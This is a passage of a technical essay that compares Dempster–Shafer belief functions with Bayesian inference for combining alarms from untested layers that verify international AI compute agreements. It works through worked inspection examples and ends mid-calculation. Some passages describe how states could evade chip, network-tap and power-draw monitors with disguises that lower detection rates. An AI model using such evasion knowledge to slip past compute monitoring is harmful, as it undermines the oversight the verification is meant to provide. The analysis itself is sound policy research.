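# Dempster–Shafer and Bayesian methods for combining evidence from untested monitoring layers

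## The reports to be combined and what makes a layer untested

Dempster–Shafer theory and Bayesian statistics are both ways to combine uncertain evidence from several sources into one judgment. A Bayesian gives each possible answer a probability and revises the probabilities as reports come in. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed Dempster–Shafer theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It uses mass functions, which let an analyst leave part of the weight of the evidence on "unknown". The choice between the two methods matters most when nobody knows how often a source is wrong.

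Governments would be in that position if they had to monitor an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Suppose several states agree to limit the training of large AI models, in which thousands of specialised chips run for months to produce a new system. Each state would want to check that the others comply. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that every tool for checking compliance is imperfect, and conclude that states will often have to combine several tools with different weaknesses. Each such tool is a *layer*, meaning one monitoring method that reports on whether a party complies.

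*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it is the most detailed of the proposals. In the first layer, security features inside the AI chips would log traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis. Two more layers use devices outside the chips. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange, so an analyst can compare the traffic with the work the operator declared. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, which helps a verifier check that the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. The other three layers, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies.

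Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they report that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, the taps and the sensors until research advances substantially. They rate the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers as unclear. The effectiveness of interviews, for example, depends on how well accomplices can lie.

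### Error rates and Bayes' rule

In each review period a layer gives one of two reports: an *alarm*, when something looks wrong, or *silence*. The site under review is either in violation (V) or in compliance (C). Two probabilities then describe how good the layer is:

d = P(alarm | V), the detection rate

f = P(alarm | C), the false-alarm rate

The vertical bar means "given". Both rates depend on the length of the review period, and published figures do not always use the same one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, set a power-meter detector to a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation. A day has 288 such observations, so a verifier who treated each as a separate review would face about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. Kimpson et al. can hold the false-alarm rate to 0.1% when they pool a day of observations into a single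 verdict.

Neither d nor f is what a government wants to know, which is the probability of a violation given the reports. That also depends on the *base rate*, the probability of a violation before any layer has reported. Bayes' rule ties these quantities together, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

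odds of V after a report = odds of V before it × P(report | V) / P(report | C)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is under violation than under compliance. It equals d/f for an alarm and (1 − d)/(1 − f) for silence.

An alarm from a layer with d = 90% and f = 2% has a likelihood ratio of 45. If the base rate is 1%, the alarm raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 45:99, a probability of 31%. Even with a good detector, a single alarm is more likely to come from a compliant site, because violations are rare. Silence from the same layer has a likelihood ratio of about 0.10 and lowers the probability of a violation to 0.1%. If d fell below f, which could happen if an operator hid violations skilfully enough, an alarm would be mild evidence of compliance.

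To combine several layers, the analyst multiplies their likelihood ratios. This is valid only if the layers err independently, meaning that, given the true state of the site, one layer's report does not change the probability of another's. When Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", they mean that each offers a separate assurance of compliance, which is a weaker condition than statistical independence. A country that keeps its hidden project small makes it harder to find with a network tap, a power meter or a whistleblower programme, so these layers will tend to miss it together.

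### Why compliant sites reveal f and not d

Suppose a layer with false-alarm rate f carries out 200 reviews of compliant sites and raises 4 alarms. The probability of that record, in any particular order, is f⁴(1 − f)¹⁹⁶. This doesn't depend on the detection rate, so no number of such reviews can show whether the layer catches almost every violation or none. A layer is *untested* if nobody has measured its detection rate against a real violator, even if its false-alarm rate is well known.

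*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows this in hardware. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip AI developers use for training, and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A statistical model of those recordings then flagged any current that looked different. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training that he had planted among permitted work, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson also ran a flawed version, in which one kind of permitted work was included in the data used to set the alarm threshold but not in the data used to build the model. The flawed monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so on a compliant site it would have had a slightly better record than the sound one.

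Even the estimate of f assumes that the sites behind the 200 reviews complied, which a verifier can seldom know for certain. If two of the reviews (1%) were of violating sites, two of the four alarms might have been correct, in which case the false-alarm rate would be about 1% instead of 2%. The sample is also small, so 4 alarms in 200 reviews are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.5% to 5%. More reviews would narrow that interval but would not help estimate d.

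The detection rate d also depends on the opponent as well as the layer. Kimpson summarises two other experiments from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, in which classifiers identified AI training with 97% to 98% accuracy. Against some disguises that were new to the classifiers, detection fell as low as 48% in the first experiment and 43% in the second, though Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with an additional test. A detection rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the violator, which a state that intends to cheat will not provide.

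### What had been tried by December 2026

Researchers published many detection rates in 2026, all from violations they had planted or simulated. Kimpson's 188 episodes come from a single chip running a small model, and he did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector. Kimpson and colleagues worked at the scale of a whole data centre, but they acknowledge that their evidence is synthetic, since the power traces came from a mathematical model. Their detector found at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and still found at least 87% over a day against the strongest of the eight hiding strategies they tried. But in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers find that power readings alone place only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide.

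Network taps are at an earlier stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

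Cryptographic proof is a partial exception, because mathematics can limit how often a false claim gets through without anyone having to catch a cheat. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proof takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use, and Anthropic does not promise that the published protocol, its formal proof and the running code all match. The guarantee also covers only the reply in question, not what else the operator's chips were doing, so the detection rate for a secret training run is still unknown.

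Two pilots come closer to field conditions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that uses network taps and a rack of H200 chips to check declared work by rerunning it. It also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, whose results are public. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of instrumented servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes what it finds, including failures. No results from the testbed appear to be public as of December 2026. They would be more useful than most of the figures above because a red team chooses its own ways to cheat, though it is still not equivalent to a state with an intelligence service and years to prepare.

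The field is still growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting in May on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them immediately and verifiable after five years of serious effort, and no layer has entered service since. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a forum survey of 1 December, also concludes that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today", though its author disclaims expertise and says he relied heavily on AI for the research.

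### One alarm and two silences

An example with invented figures shows how not knowing the detection rate d affects a decision. Three layers monitor a data centre that a state has declared to the other parties, and the question is whether the site is in violation or in compliance. The base rate of violation is 1%. Each layer has raised 4 alarms in 200 reviews of sites presumed compliant, so its false-alarm rate f is 2%. Nobody knows any of the detection rates. In this review period, the first layer raises an alarm and the other two are silent.

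The other parties can demand an intrusive inspection, which is worthwhile if the probability of a violation exceeds 5%. This threshold assumes that the benefit of discovering a violation is twenty times the burden of an inspection, including the money, the friction and the secrets inspectors might learn. Sensor data cannot determine such a threshold. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In Daley's account, each number reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a technical finding.

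If the layers err independently, the combined likelihood ratio is

(d₁ / 0.02) × ((1 − d₂) / 0.98) × ((1 − d₃) / 0.98)

and it has to exceed about 5.2 to lift the probability from 1% to more than 5%. An analyst who simply guesses the detection rates gets the following.

| Guess for d₁, d₂, d₃ | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of violation | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.47 | 0.5% | No |
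| 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.5 | 6.2% | Yes |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 4.2 | 4.1% | No |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 38 | 28% | Yes |

The reports are the same in every row. If the layers are excellent, the reports weigh against an inspection, because two excellent layers are very unlikely to have both missed a real violation. The reports also weigh against an inspection if the layers are poor, because an alarm from a poor layer is weak evidence. If the layers are mediocre, the reports favour an inspection. Asking the analyst to be "cautious" about quality therefore doesn't help, because lowering all three guesses together can move the answer in either direction.

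A government that acts on such a calculation will have to defend it, so the assumptions must be visible enough for anyone who disagrees to identify the number they dispute. The second row of the table meets this requirement, but a bare statement that the probability is 6% does not. The judgment must also respond sensibly to new evidence. If the second layer also raised an alarm, the 50% guesses would give a probability of 76%, which is a change in the right direction and of a believable size. A method would be suspect if one further report left its result unchanged or made it certain.

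Someone must also be able to bound the error rates. In this case, we can do so for false accusations using only f. At a compliant site, the chance that at least one of three independent layers raises an alarm is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, so a policy of inspecting after any alarm would trigger an inspection in about one in seventeen reviews of compliant sites. Bounding the rate of missed violations requires knowing something about d, and without further information about d, we can't put that bound below 100%.

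The combined judgment is hardest to defend when the accused party challenges it. Its lawyers can accept every report and every false-alarm rate and still choose the first row of the table, which assumes that the two silent layers are excellent. They can then argue that the silence clears the site, because the probability of a violation is only 0.5%. The accuser can answer with the last row, which assumes that the silent layers would miss nearly every violation and gives a probability of 28%. Neither side has measured how well these layers detect violations, and a judgment that depends on the accuser's own guess gives the accused no reason to allow access to the site.

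## The case for belief functions

With one alarm and two silences, the decision to inspect depended on detection rates that nobody had measured. Supporters of belief functions argue that an analyst who lacks a number should be able to say so instead of guessing one. Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, explains the idea with a witness. His friend Betty tells him that a limb has fallen on his car, and he puts the probability that she is reliable at 0.9. If she is reliable, a limb has fallen. If she is unreliable, her statement may still be true, but it gives him no evidence either way. Her report therefore justifies a 0.9 degree of belief that a limb fell and a zero degree of belief that no limb fell, with the remaining 0.1 supporting neither answer. The zero means only that Betty has given him no reason to think the car is unharmed.

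Many Bayesians would divide that remainder. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) imagines a murder witness with a reliability of 0.7 who testifies that the killer is male. If the prior probability that the killer is male is 0.5, the Bayesian probability after the testimony is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets accepts the 0.7, which the testimony justifies. He rejects the other 0.15 because it would be relevant only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male.

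We can treat an alarm from an untested layer like Betty's report. If the layer is reliable, there is a violation, but if it is unreliable, the alarm supports neither violation nor compliance.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a *frame*, which is a list of mutually exclusive answers to the question being asked. For the data centre the frame is {V, C}, violation or compliance. A *mass function* m assigns weights that sum to one to sets of answers. Here three sets can carry weight: {V}, {C} and {V, C}. Weight on {V, C} means "one of these, unknown which", or *unknown* for short. Two totals then describe the support for any set of answers A:

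Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every non-empty set B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that has an answer in common with A

Bel(A), the *belief* in A, is the total weight assigned to propositions that imply A. Pl(A), the *plausibility* of A, is the total weight assigned to propositions that do not contradict A, which equals 1 minus the belief that A is false. After Betty's report, the claim that a limb fell has belief 0.9 and plausibility 1, and the claim that no limb fell has belief 0 and plausibility 0.1.

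Weight on a set can later move to one of its subsets. Smets continues the murder case with two male suspects, Phil and Tom. The testimony puts 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and does not divide it between them. If the police then clear Phil, the whole 0.7 transfers to Tom.

Smets also argues that probabilities cannot express complete ignorance. Someone writes three propositions on three sheets of paper labelled A, B and C. You know that exactly one is true, but you have no idea what any of them says. By symmetry, you should believe each to the same degree. Smets adds that you have no more reason to believe C than to believe "A or B", so those degrees should be equal too. Probabilities can't satisfy both conditions, because if each sheet gets 1/3, "A or B" gets 2/3. Belief functions can, but only if all these beliefs are zero and all the weight is on the full set. A Bayesian can reject the second condition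 because "A or B" is true in two cases out of three. The argument therefore persuades only those who think belief needs evidence and counting cases is not evidence.

Organisations with poor data have found this attractive. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus* (2007), Dempster writes that he returned to the theory in the late 1990s partly because scientific and operational agencies had asked him for advice on assessing probabilities. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends the theory as a potentially valuable tool when experiments cannot measure a quantity precisely or when the knowledge comes from experts. Both conditions hold for untested layers.

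In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer objects to reading belief and plausibility as the lower and upper limits of an unknown probability. They look like such limits, and many users read them that way, but he says he chose the name "belief function" to prevent this. The 0.9 is the frequency with which witnesses like Betty are reliable. It doesn't measure or limit how often a limb has fallen on a car when someone reports one.

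### Dempster's rule and discounting

To combine two mass functions m₁ and m₂, *Dempster's rule* multiplies every weight in one by every weight in the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have no answer in common, and the total of their products is the *conflict*, K. The rule discards this part and rescales the rest so that it sums to one:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all X and Y whose common part is A] / (1 − K)

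Suppose that Sally, who is also reliable with probability 0.9, independently tells Shafer that a limb fell. The probability that both women are unreliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the belief that a limb fell rises to 0.99. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces this special case of the theory to George Hooper, an English bishop who published a rule for concurrent testimony in 1699.

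If Sally says instead that no limb fell, the two women cannot both be reliable. The probability that both were reliable was 0.81, which is the conflict K. The remaining possibilities are that only Betty is reliable (0.09), that only Sally is (0.09) and that neither is (0.01). Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives a belief of 9/19 that a limb fell and 9/19 that none did, with 1/19 unknown. A counterexample by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh began a well-known dispute over whether it is reasonable to discard so much weight.

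*Discounting* is the standard way to express doubt about a source. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, defines it with a discount rate α between 0 and 1:

discounted m = (1 − α) × m + α × (all weight on unknown)

A report of "violation" puts a weight of 1 on {V}. After discounting at α = 0.1, it puts 0.9 on {V} and 0.1 on unknown, just as Betty's testimony did. At α = 1 the analyst ignores the source entirely.

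A base rate can enter the calculation as one more mass function, with 0.01 on {V} and 0.99 on {C}. It leaves nothing on unknown, so when Dempster's rule combines it with the evidence, every surviving product falls on {V} or {C}, and the result is an ordinary probability. The weight on {V} is multiplied by everything in the evidence that does not contradict V, which is Pl(V), and likewise for C. Hence

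odds of V after the evidence = odds of V before it × Pl(V) / Pl(C)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a ratio of plausibilities in place of the likelihood ratio.

### When the evidence is distinct

Dempster's rule is valid only for independent evidence. Shafer recalls that his 1976 book required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Denœux explains the general idea as not counting any elementary item of evidence twice. Evidence from two experts who learned from the same experiences would not be independent in this sense, even if the experts had never met.

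The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that this leaves independence to intuition, whereas Bayesian theory defines it in a way that an analyst can check. Shafer replied that a Bayesian faces the same difficulty. An analyst can calculate whether two reports are independent within a given probability model, but has to use judgment to decide whether the model fits the case. Neither method therefore has an advantage on this point, but Shafer's reply doesn't make either of them safer.

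The analyst can sometimes fix this problem by enlarging the frame. In another of Shafer's examples, Betty and Sally both say that they heard a burglar in his house, but a dog could have misled them both. Their reports are not distinct, so he cannot combine them directly. If he adds whether a dog was present to the frame, he has three distinct items of evidence: what he knows about the dog, Betty's reliability and Sally's reliability. Monitoring layers similarly share a weakness in detecting small hidden projects, so an analyst could add project size to the frame and assess each layer separately for small and large projects. That would make the reports more nearly distinct, but it would also double the number of judgments about untested layers.

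Shafer concludes that the rule requires independence and also an absence of systematic bias, which is harder to ensure when an opponent is involved. He justifies the rule by imagining a truthful message sent in a code picked at random from a known list. We don't know which code was used, so we decode the message with each one and weight the results by the codes' probabilities. This works if whoever writes the message knows nothing about the codes. A writer who knew the code could choose a message that would be misleading when decoded with most of the others. A state that has studied how the layers fail, and plans its violation around those failures, would introduce this kind of bias.

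### The transferable belief model

Smets thought that the name "Dempster–Shafer theory" covered several incompatible theories, and he blamed most of the errors in the literature on people who applied Dempster's rule without asking which theory they were using. His version is the *transferable belief model*, named after the transfer of weight in the case of Phil and Tom. It treats degrees of belief as basic, without appealing to an underlying probability. It also omits the rescaling step in Dempster's rule, so conflicting weight stays on the empty set, where an analyst can see how much there is.

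*The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) separates belief from decision. People hold beliefs as belief functions at a *credal* level, then turn them into probabilities at a *pignistic* level (from the Latin *pignus*, a bet) in order to act. The usual argument for probabilities is that anyone who bets without them can be led into incoherent choices. Smets accepts this argument for decisions but denies that it applies to the beliefs behind them.

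When a decision is due, the analyst rescales the weights to remove any conflict and then splits the weight on each set equally among its answers. For the frame {V, C}, the *pignistic probability* of a violation is

BetP(V) = m({V}) + m({V, C}) / 2

For the murder witness this gives 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, which Smets rejected as a statement of belief. His result differs from a Bayesian's once more evidence arrives, because he updates the belief function and not the 0.85. If a second witness, also 0.7 reliable, independently says that the killer is male, the belief rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 and the pignistic probability to 0.955. A Bayesian who assumes that unreliable witnesses guess at random gets 0.97.

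Under the equal split, an analyst with no evidence has a pignistic probability of violation of 50%. This is far above the 5% at which an inspection is worthwhile, so complete ignorance would justify inspecting every site. The probability also depends on how the frame lists the answers. If "violation" is divided into "secret training run" and "other breach", the same analyst's probability of violation rises to two-thirds. The belief in a violation is zero in both cases, so the problem comes from converting belief to probability. Using a base rate instead of the equal split avoids this, but the analyst then needs evidence for the base rate.

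### The three layers with discounted reports

Suppose an analyst in the three-layer example trusts alarms more than silences, because the layers seldom raise false alarms and nobody knows how much they miss. She gives the alarm a weight of 0.9 and each silence a weight of 0.5. The two silences together leave 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on unknown and put 0.75 on {C}. Combining them with the alarm gives four products:

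| | Silences: C (0.75) | Silences: unknown (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm: V (0.9)** | contradictory, 0.675 | V, 0.225 |
| **Alarm: unknown (0.1)** | C, 0.075 | unknown, 0.025 |

The conflict K is 0.675, which leaves 0.325 to be rescaled to one. The belief in a violation is 0.225/0.325 = 0.69 and its plausibility is 0.250/0.325 = 0.77. The pignistic probability is 0.73, which would easily justify an inspection.

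Including the base rate reverses that conclusion. The plausibility of compliance is 0.100/0.325 = 0.31, so the ratio of plausibilities is 2.5 and the probability of a violation rises only from 1% to 2.5%, which is below the threshold. If the analyst gives the silences no weight, the belief in a violation is 0.9, the ratio is 10 and the probability is 9.2%, which is above the threshold. With the alarm's weight fixed at 0.9, the decision depends on whether the analyst gives each silence a weight above or below about 0.28.

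Smets might object to using the base rate at all. In the murder case, he argues that facts about who commits most crimes should not count against a particular suspect, which is an attractive principle for a state accused of cheating. But a forecast that ignores the base rate can be far too high. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 reviews are of violating sites and 990 are of compliant ones. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, compliant sites would produce this exact pattern of reports about 19 times (990 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98). Violating sites could produce it at most 10 times. At most 10 of 29 such patterns, or 34.5%, would therefore come from violators, however well or badly the layers detected violations. A government that used the pignistic probability of 73% as a forecast would overestimate the chance of a violation by a factor of at least two.

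Discounting has an advantage over guessing detection rates because each doubt has a predictable effect. Lowering the weight of an alarm always makes a violation less probable, and lowering the weight of a silence always makes it more probable. But the result depends heavily on the decision to trust alarms more than silences. If the analyst had given all three reports the same weight, whatever it was, the alarm would have cancelled one silence and the other would have pushed the probability below 1%. The calculation also makes no direct use of the measured false-alarm rate.

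The silent layers may also overlap. If both are silent because neither can detect small projects, the second silence adds little to the first. For such cases, Denœux proposes the *cautious rule*, under which combining a piece of evidence with itself changes nothing. When two reports support the same answer, the rule keeps the stronger one and ignores the other. The two silences then put 0.5 on {C} instead of 0.75, which raises the belief in a violation to 0.82 and the probability after applying the base rate to 4.8%, just below the threshold. The rule makes sense when the overlap is unknown and possibly complete, but it discards real evidence if the layers are distinct.

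### The three layers with an unknown detection rate

Smets's *generalized Bayesian theorem* suits untested layers better because it uses the false-alarm rate and requires no guess at the detection rate. For each answer in the frame, the analyst provides a belief function over the possible reports (Cuzzolin, 2024, *Reasoning with random sets*). For compliance, this is an ordinary probability distribution, with 0.02 on an alarm and 0.98 on silence. For violation, the detection rate d is unknown, so all the weight goes on "alarm or silence, unknown which".

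For each answer, the theorem then uses the plausibility of the actual report if that answer were true. One minus this plausibility becomes weight against the answer, and the rest goes to unknown. An alarm has a plausibility of 0.02 under compliance, so it puts 0.98 against C, which in a frame of two answers means 0.98 on V. A silence has a plausibility of 0.98 under compliance, so it puts 0.02 on V. Both reports have a plausibility of 1 under violation, so neither puts any weight against V.

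All three reports now support a violation to some extent, and there is no conflict. The weight left on unknown is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.019, so the belief in a violation is 0.98 and its plausibility is 1. After the base rate, the probability is 34.5%. The results so far are:

| Treatment of the reports | Belief in V | Plausibility of V | Pignistic probability | After the 1% base rate | Inspect after the base rate? |
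|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting: alarm 0.9, silences 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 2.5% | No |
| The same, with the cautious rule for the silences | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 4.8% | No |
| Discounting: alarm 0.9, silences 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 9.2% | Yes |
| Generalized Bayesian theorem, d unknown | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 34.5% | Yes |

The last probability equals the maximum from the count of 1,000 reviews because, under violation, the theorem gives each report the highest probability that the analyst's ignorance allows. This assumes that the first layer catches every violation and the other two catch none, which is the guess least favorable to the accused state. Similarly, if the analyst is sure only that each detection rate lies between 30% and 90%, the theorem uses 90% for the alarm and 30% for the silent layers, and the probability is 19%. If the analyst knows the detection rates exactly,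 the theorem gives the same answer as Bayes' rule once the base rate is included. The accused state could reasonably complain that a method advertised as neutral about d resolves every doubt against the state.

The bias grows as reports accumulate. Suppose a single layer reviews a site 100 times and raises 2 alarms, exactly what a 2% false-alarm rate predicts for a compliant site. The plausibility of that record under compliance is 0.02² × 0.98⁹⁸, or about 0.00006. Under violation it is 1, because an unknown detection rate is compatible with any report. If the analyst treats each review as separate evidence about the same lasting state, the probability of a violation rises from 1% to more than 99%. This error arises because the calculation allows the detection rate to be 100% in the two reviews with alarms and zero in the other 98. If one unknown rate had to cover all 100 reviews, the best-fitting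 value would be 2%, the same as the false-alarm rate, and the record would not favour violation. The theorem can therefore give a defensible upper limit for a single set of reports, but an analyst can't safely apply it review after review without some model of how the detection rate stays the same.

### Where the weights come from

The main objection to discounting is that nobody can say where weights such as 0.9 and 0.5 come from. An analyst who refuses to guess a detection rate but then picks a discount rate has replaced one guess with another. The theory's supporters know of the problem. Cuzzolin notes that even the choice of combination rule seems to depend on information about the reliability and independence of the sources, which he calls "hardly accessible".

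Shafer gives Betty a weight of 0.9 because witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time in his experience, even though none of them ever told him about a tree. The weight comes from a class of similar sources, which may have reported on different questions. A monitoring analyst could therefore borrow a record from elsewhere, such as that of network monitors that look for intruders in company systems. But the analyst would have to decide which sources are similar enough. A record against ordinary criminals, or against staff who weren't trying to hide anything, may have little bearing on a state that knows which layers it has to get past.

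When there is no such record, Shafer sets weights by comparing the strength of the evidence with that of testimony from more or less reliable witnesses. He did this for a house he owned in Kansas, to work out whether its concrete-floored section was older than its oak-floored one. Of his five clues, he gave the strongest, concrete under a partition that seemed to be part of the concrete floor, a weight of 0.98. He gave 0.08 to a neighbour's opinion that the building began as a quarry office. Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.98 that the concrete section came first. His Bayesian analysis of the same clues, with prior probabilities and likelihoods chosen by judgment, also gave 0.98. The agreement suggests that the choice of method matters little when the evidence is strong and mostly consistent. It doesn't validate the weights, since Shafer made both sets of judgments. In his retrospective,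 he says that such analyses are legitimate arguments "which may or may not be persuasive". That standard is adequate for a homeowner's decisions about his own house, but an accused state has strong reasons to remain unpersuaded.

The other reply is that an analyst can learn the weights from cases in which the true answer is known. She discounts each of the layer's reports at some rate, computes the pignistic probabilities and measures how far they are from the truth. The best discount rate is the one that makes the total distance as small as possible. She can also adjust the rates of several layers together, so that their combined judgment fits the known cases. With two possible answers and squared distances, the solution for a single layer is simple. A report with weight w gives the reported answer a pignistic probability of (1 + w)/2. If the layer is right in a fraction p of the known cases,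 the best weight is

w = 2p − 1

or zero if the layer is right less than half the time. A weight of 0.9 therefore requires a layer that is right in 95% of cases, and a weight of 0.5 requires one that is right in 75%. This turns the weights into something that an opponent can check.

The method needs known violations as well as known compliance, and an untested layer has a record only on compliance. If the analyst applies it anyway to the 200 reviews of presumably compliant sites, the layer was right 196 times, so p is 98% and its reports receive a weight of 0.96. With that weight on all three reports, the two silences outweigh the alarm, and once the base rate is included, the probability of a violation falls to 0.04%. The weight is high only because silence is always the right answer at a compliant site. A layer that someone had unplugged would have been right all 200 times, so it would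 receive a weight of 1 and its silence would count as proof of compliance. Kimpson's flawed monitor, which missed every planted episode, would do equally well.

Learning separate weights for alarms and silences makes the problem worse. At a compliant site, every alarm is wrong and every silence is right, so alarms would get a weight of 0 and silences a weight of 1, and alarms would never count as evidence of a violation. With planted violations in the data, the method could learn sensible weights, but only for violators who behave like the people who planted them.

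## The case for treating reliability as one more unknown in Bayes' rule

Discounting and the generalized Bayesian theorem are both ways of handling an unknown detection rate d. A Bayesian would reply that Bayes' rule already handles unknown quantities. The analyst doesn't know whether the site is in violation, so she assigns that a probability. She can treat d the same way by giving it a *prior* distribution, which specifies how probable she considers each value between 0 and 1 before any reports arrive. The ordinary rules of probability then produce an answer without a new calculus.

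Maskell (2008), in *A Bayesian approach to fusing uncertain, imprecise and conflicting information*, defends this position against supporters of belief functions. He concedes that a first Bayesian model often handles uncertain or conflicting sources badly. He would keep the Bayesian rules and add whatever the model left out, such as the possibility that a source is in error. He regards the transferable belief model as a fast approximation to the full Bayesian calculation, and says nobody yet knows when the approximation does serious harm. Speed matters for tracking aircraft, but a treaty body that reviews a data centre once a month has time for the full calculation.

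### Why only the mean matters for a single report

Suppose a layer's detection rate is either 20% or 80%, and the analyst considers the two equally probable. If there is a violation, the probability of an alarm is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. This is the same as for a layer that is certain to have a detection rate of 50%. When d can take any value, the sum becomes an integral from 0 to 1:

P(alarm | V) = ∫ d × p(d) dd = the mean of d

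Here p(d) is the prior density. The probability of silence is one minus the prior mean, so only the mean of the prior affects how strong a single report from the layer is as evidence. For the same reason, the analyst can also use the mean of an uncertain base rate.

Most analysts would choose a *beta distribution* for d. Its density is proportional to dˢ⁻¹(1 − d)ᵗ⁻¹, and its mean is s/(s + t). The numbers s and t behave like counts of past catches and misses. The analyst adds one to s when the layer catches a known violation and one to t when it misses one. Beta(1, 1) is the *uniform* prior, which treats every detection rate as equally probable.

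Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both have a mean of 50%, so a first alarm has the same weight under either. But one known catch would raise the first mean to 67% and the second only to 50.05%. A Bayesian can therefore tell ignorance from a well-founded estimate of 50%, even though both produce the same probability until someone tests the layer.

Some philosophers have doubted that a probability of a probability means anything. According to *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019), interest in these "higher-order" probabilities arose because standard theory seemed unable to distinguish uncertainty from ignorance. In *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), an online copy of a paper from the 1980s, the philosopher Henry Kyburg argues that the ordinary probability must equal the average of the higher-order ones, and that a decision depends only on the ordinary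 one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl goes further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), also from the 1980s, arguing that the model that produces a probability already contains information about its accuracy. The doubt is weaker for monitoring layers because d, the share of a certain kind of violation that a layer would catch, is a fact about the world.

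### Dezert's rule for unreliable classifiers

Dezert's *Optimal Bayesian Fusion of Multiple Unreliable Classifiers* (2001) shows how to combine sources whose error rates are known. Each source reports that a target belongs to some group, such as military aircraft, or that it does not. For every possible answer, the rule multiplies the prior probability by the probability of each source's report if that answer were true. It then rescales the products to sum to one. The rule still works when sources contradict each other, as long as each has some chance of error.

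Dezert simulated two classifiers and nine possible targets 50,000 times, and the frequencies agreed closely with his formula. The simulation assumed the same error rates and independence as the formula, so it confirms the algebra but can't show that real sensors fit those assumptions.

The rule has a second form, for N sources that each supply a conclusion instead of a raw report:

P(answer | all reports) ∝ P(answer)¹⁻ᴺ × the product of P(answer | report n) over all N sources

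The first factor prevents the analyst from counting the prior N times, which matters when violations are rare. If each of the three layers has a mean detection rate of 50%, the alarm alone gives a 20% probability of violation, and each silence alone gives 0.5%. All three figures already include the 1% base rate. Dezert's rule combines them into 6.2%. An analyst who just multiplied and rescaled them would get 0.0007%, because she would count the base rate three times.

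Dezert observes that when all answers are equally probable beforehand, the correction drops out and his formula matches Dempster's rule. With a 1% base rate the correction remains, so anyone who entered the three separate conclusions into Dempster's rule as mass functions would wrongly clear the site.

Dezert says that his rule requires full knowledge of the prior probabilities and error rates, and he suggests belief functions for cases where that knowledge is missing. A Bayesian can instead put a prior on d and, when each layer has made one report, use the prior's mean in place of the unknown rate.

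### Three layers with separate doubts

In the three-layer case, suppose the analyst gives each detection rate a uniform prior and treats the three rates as independent. This means that learning how good one layer is would tell her nothing about the others. Each mean is 0.5, so:

P(reports | V) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

P(reports | C) = 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0192

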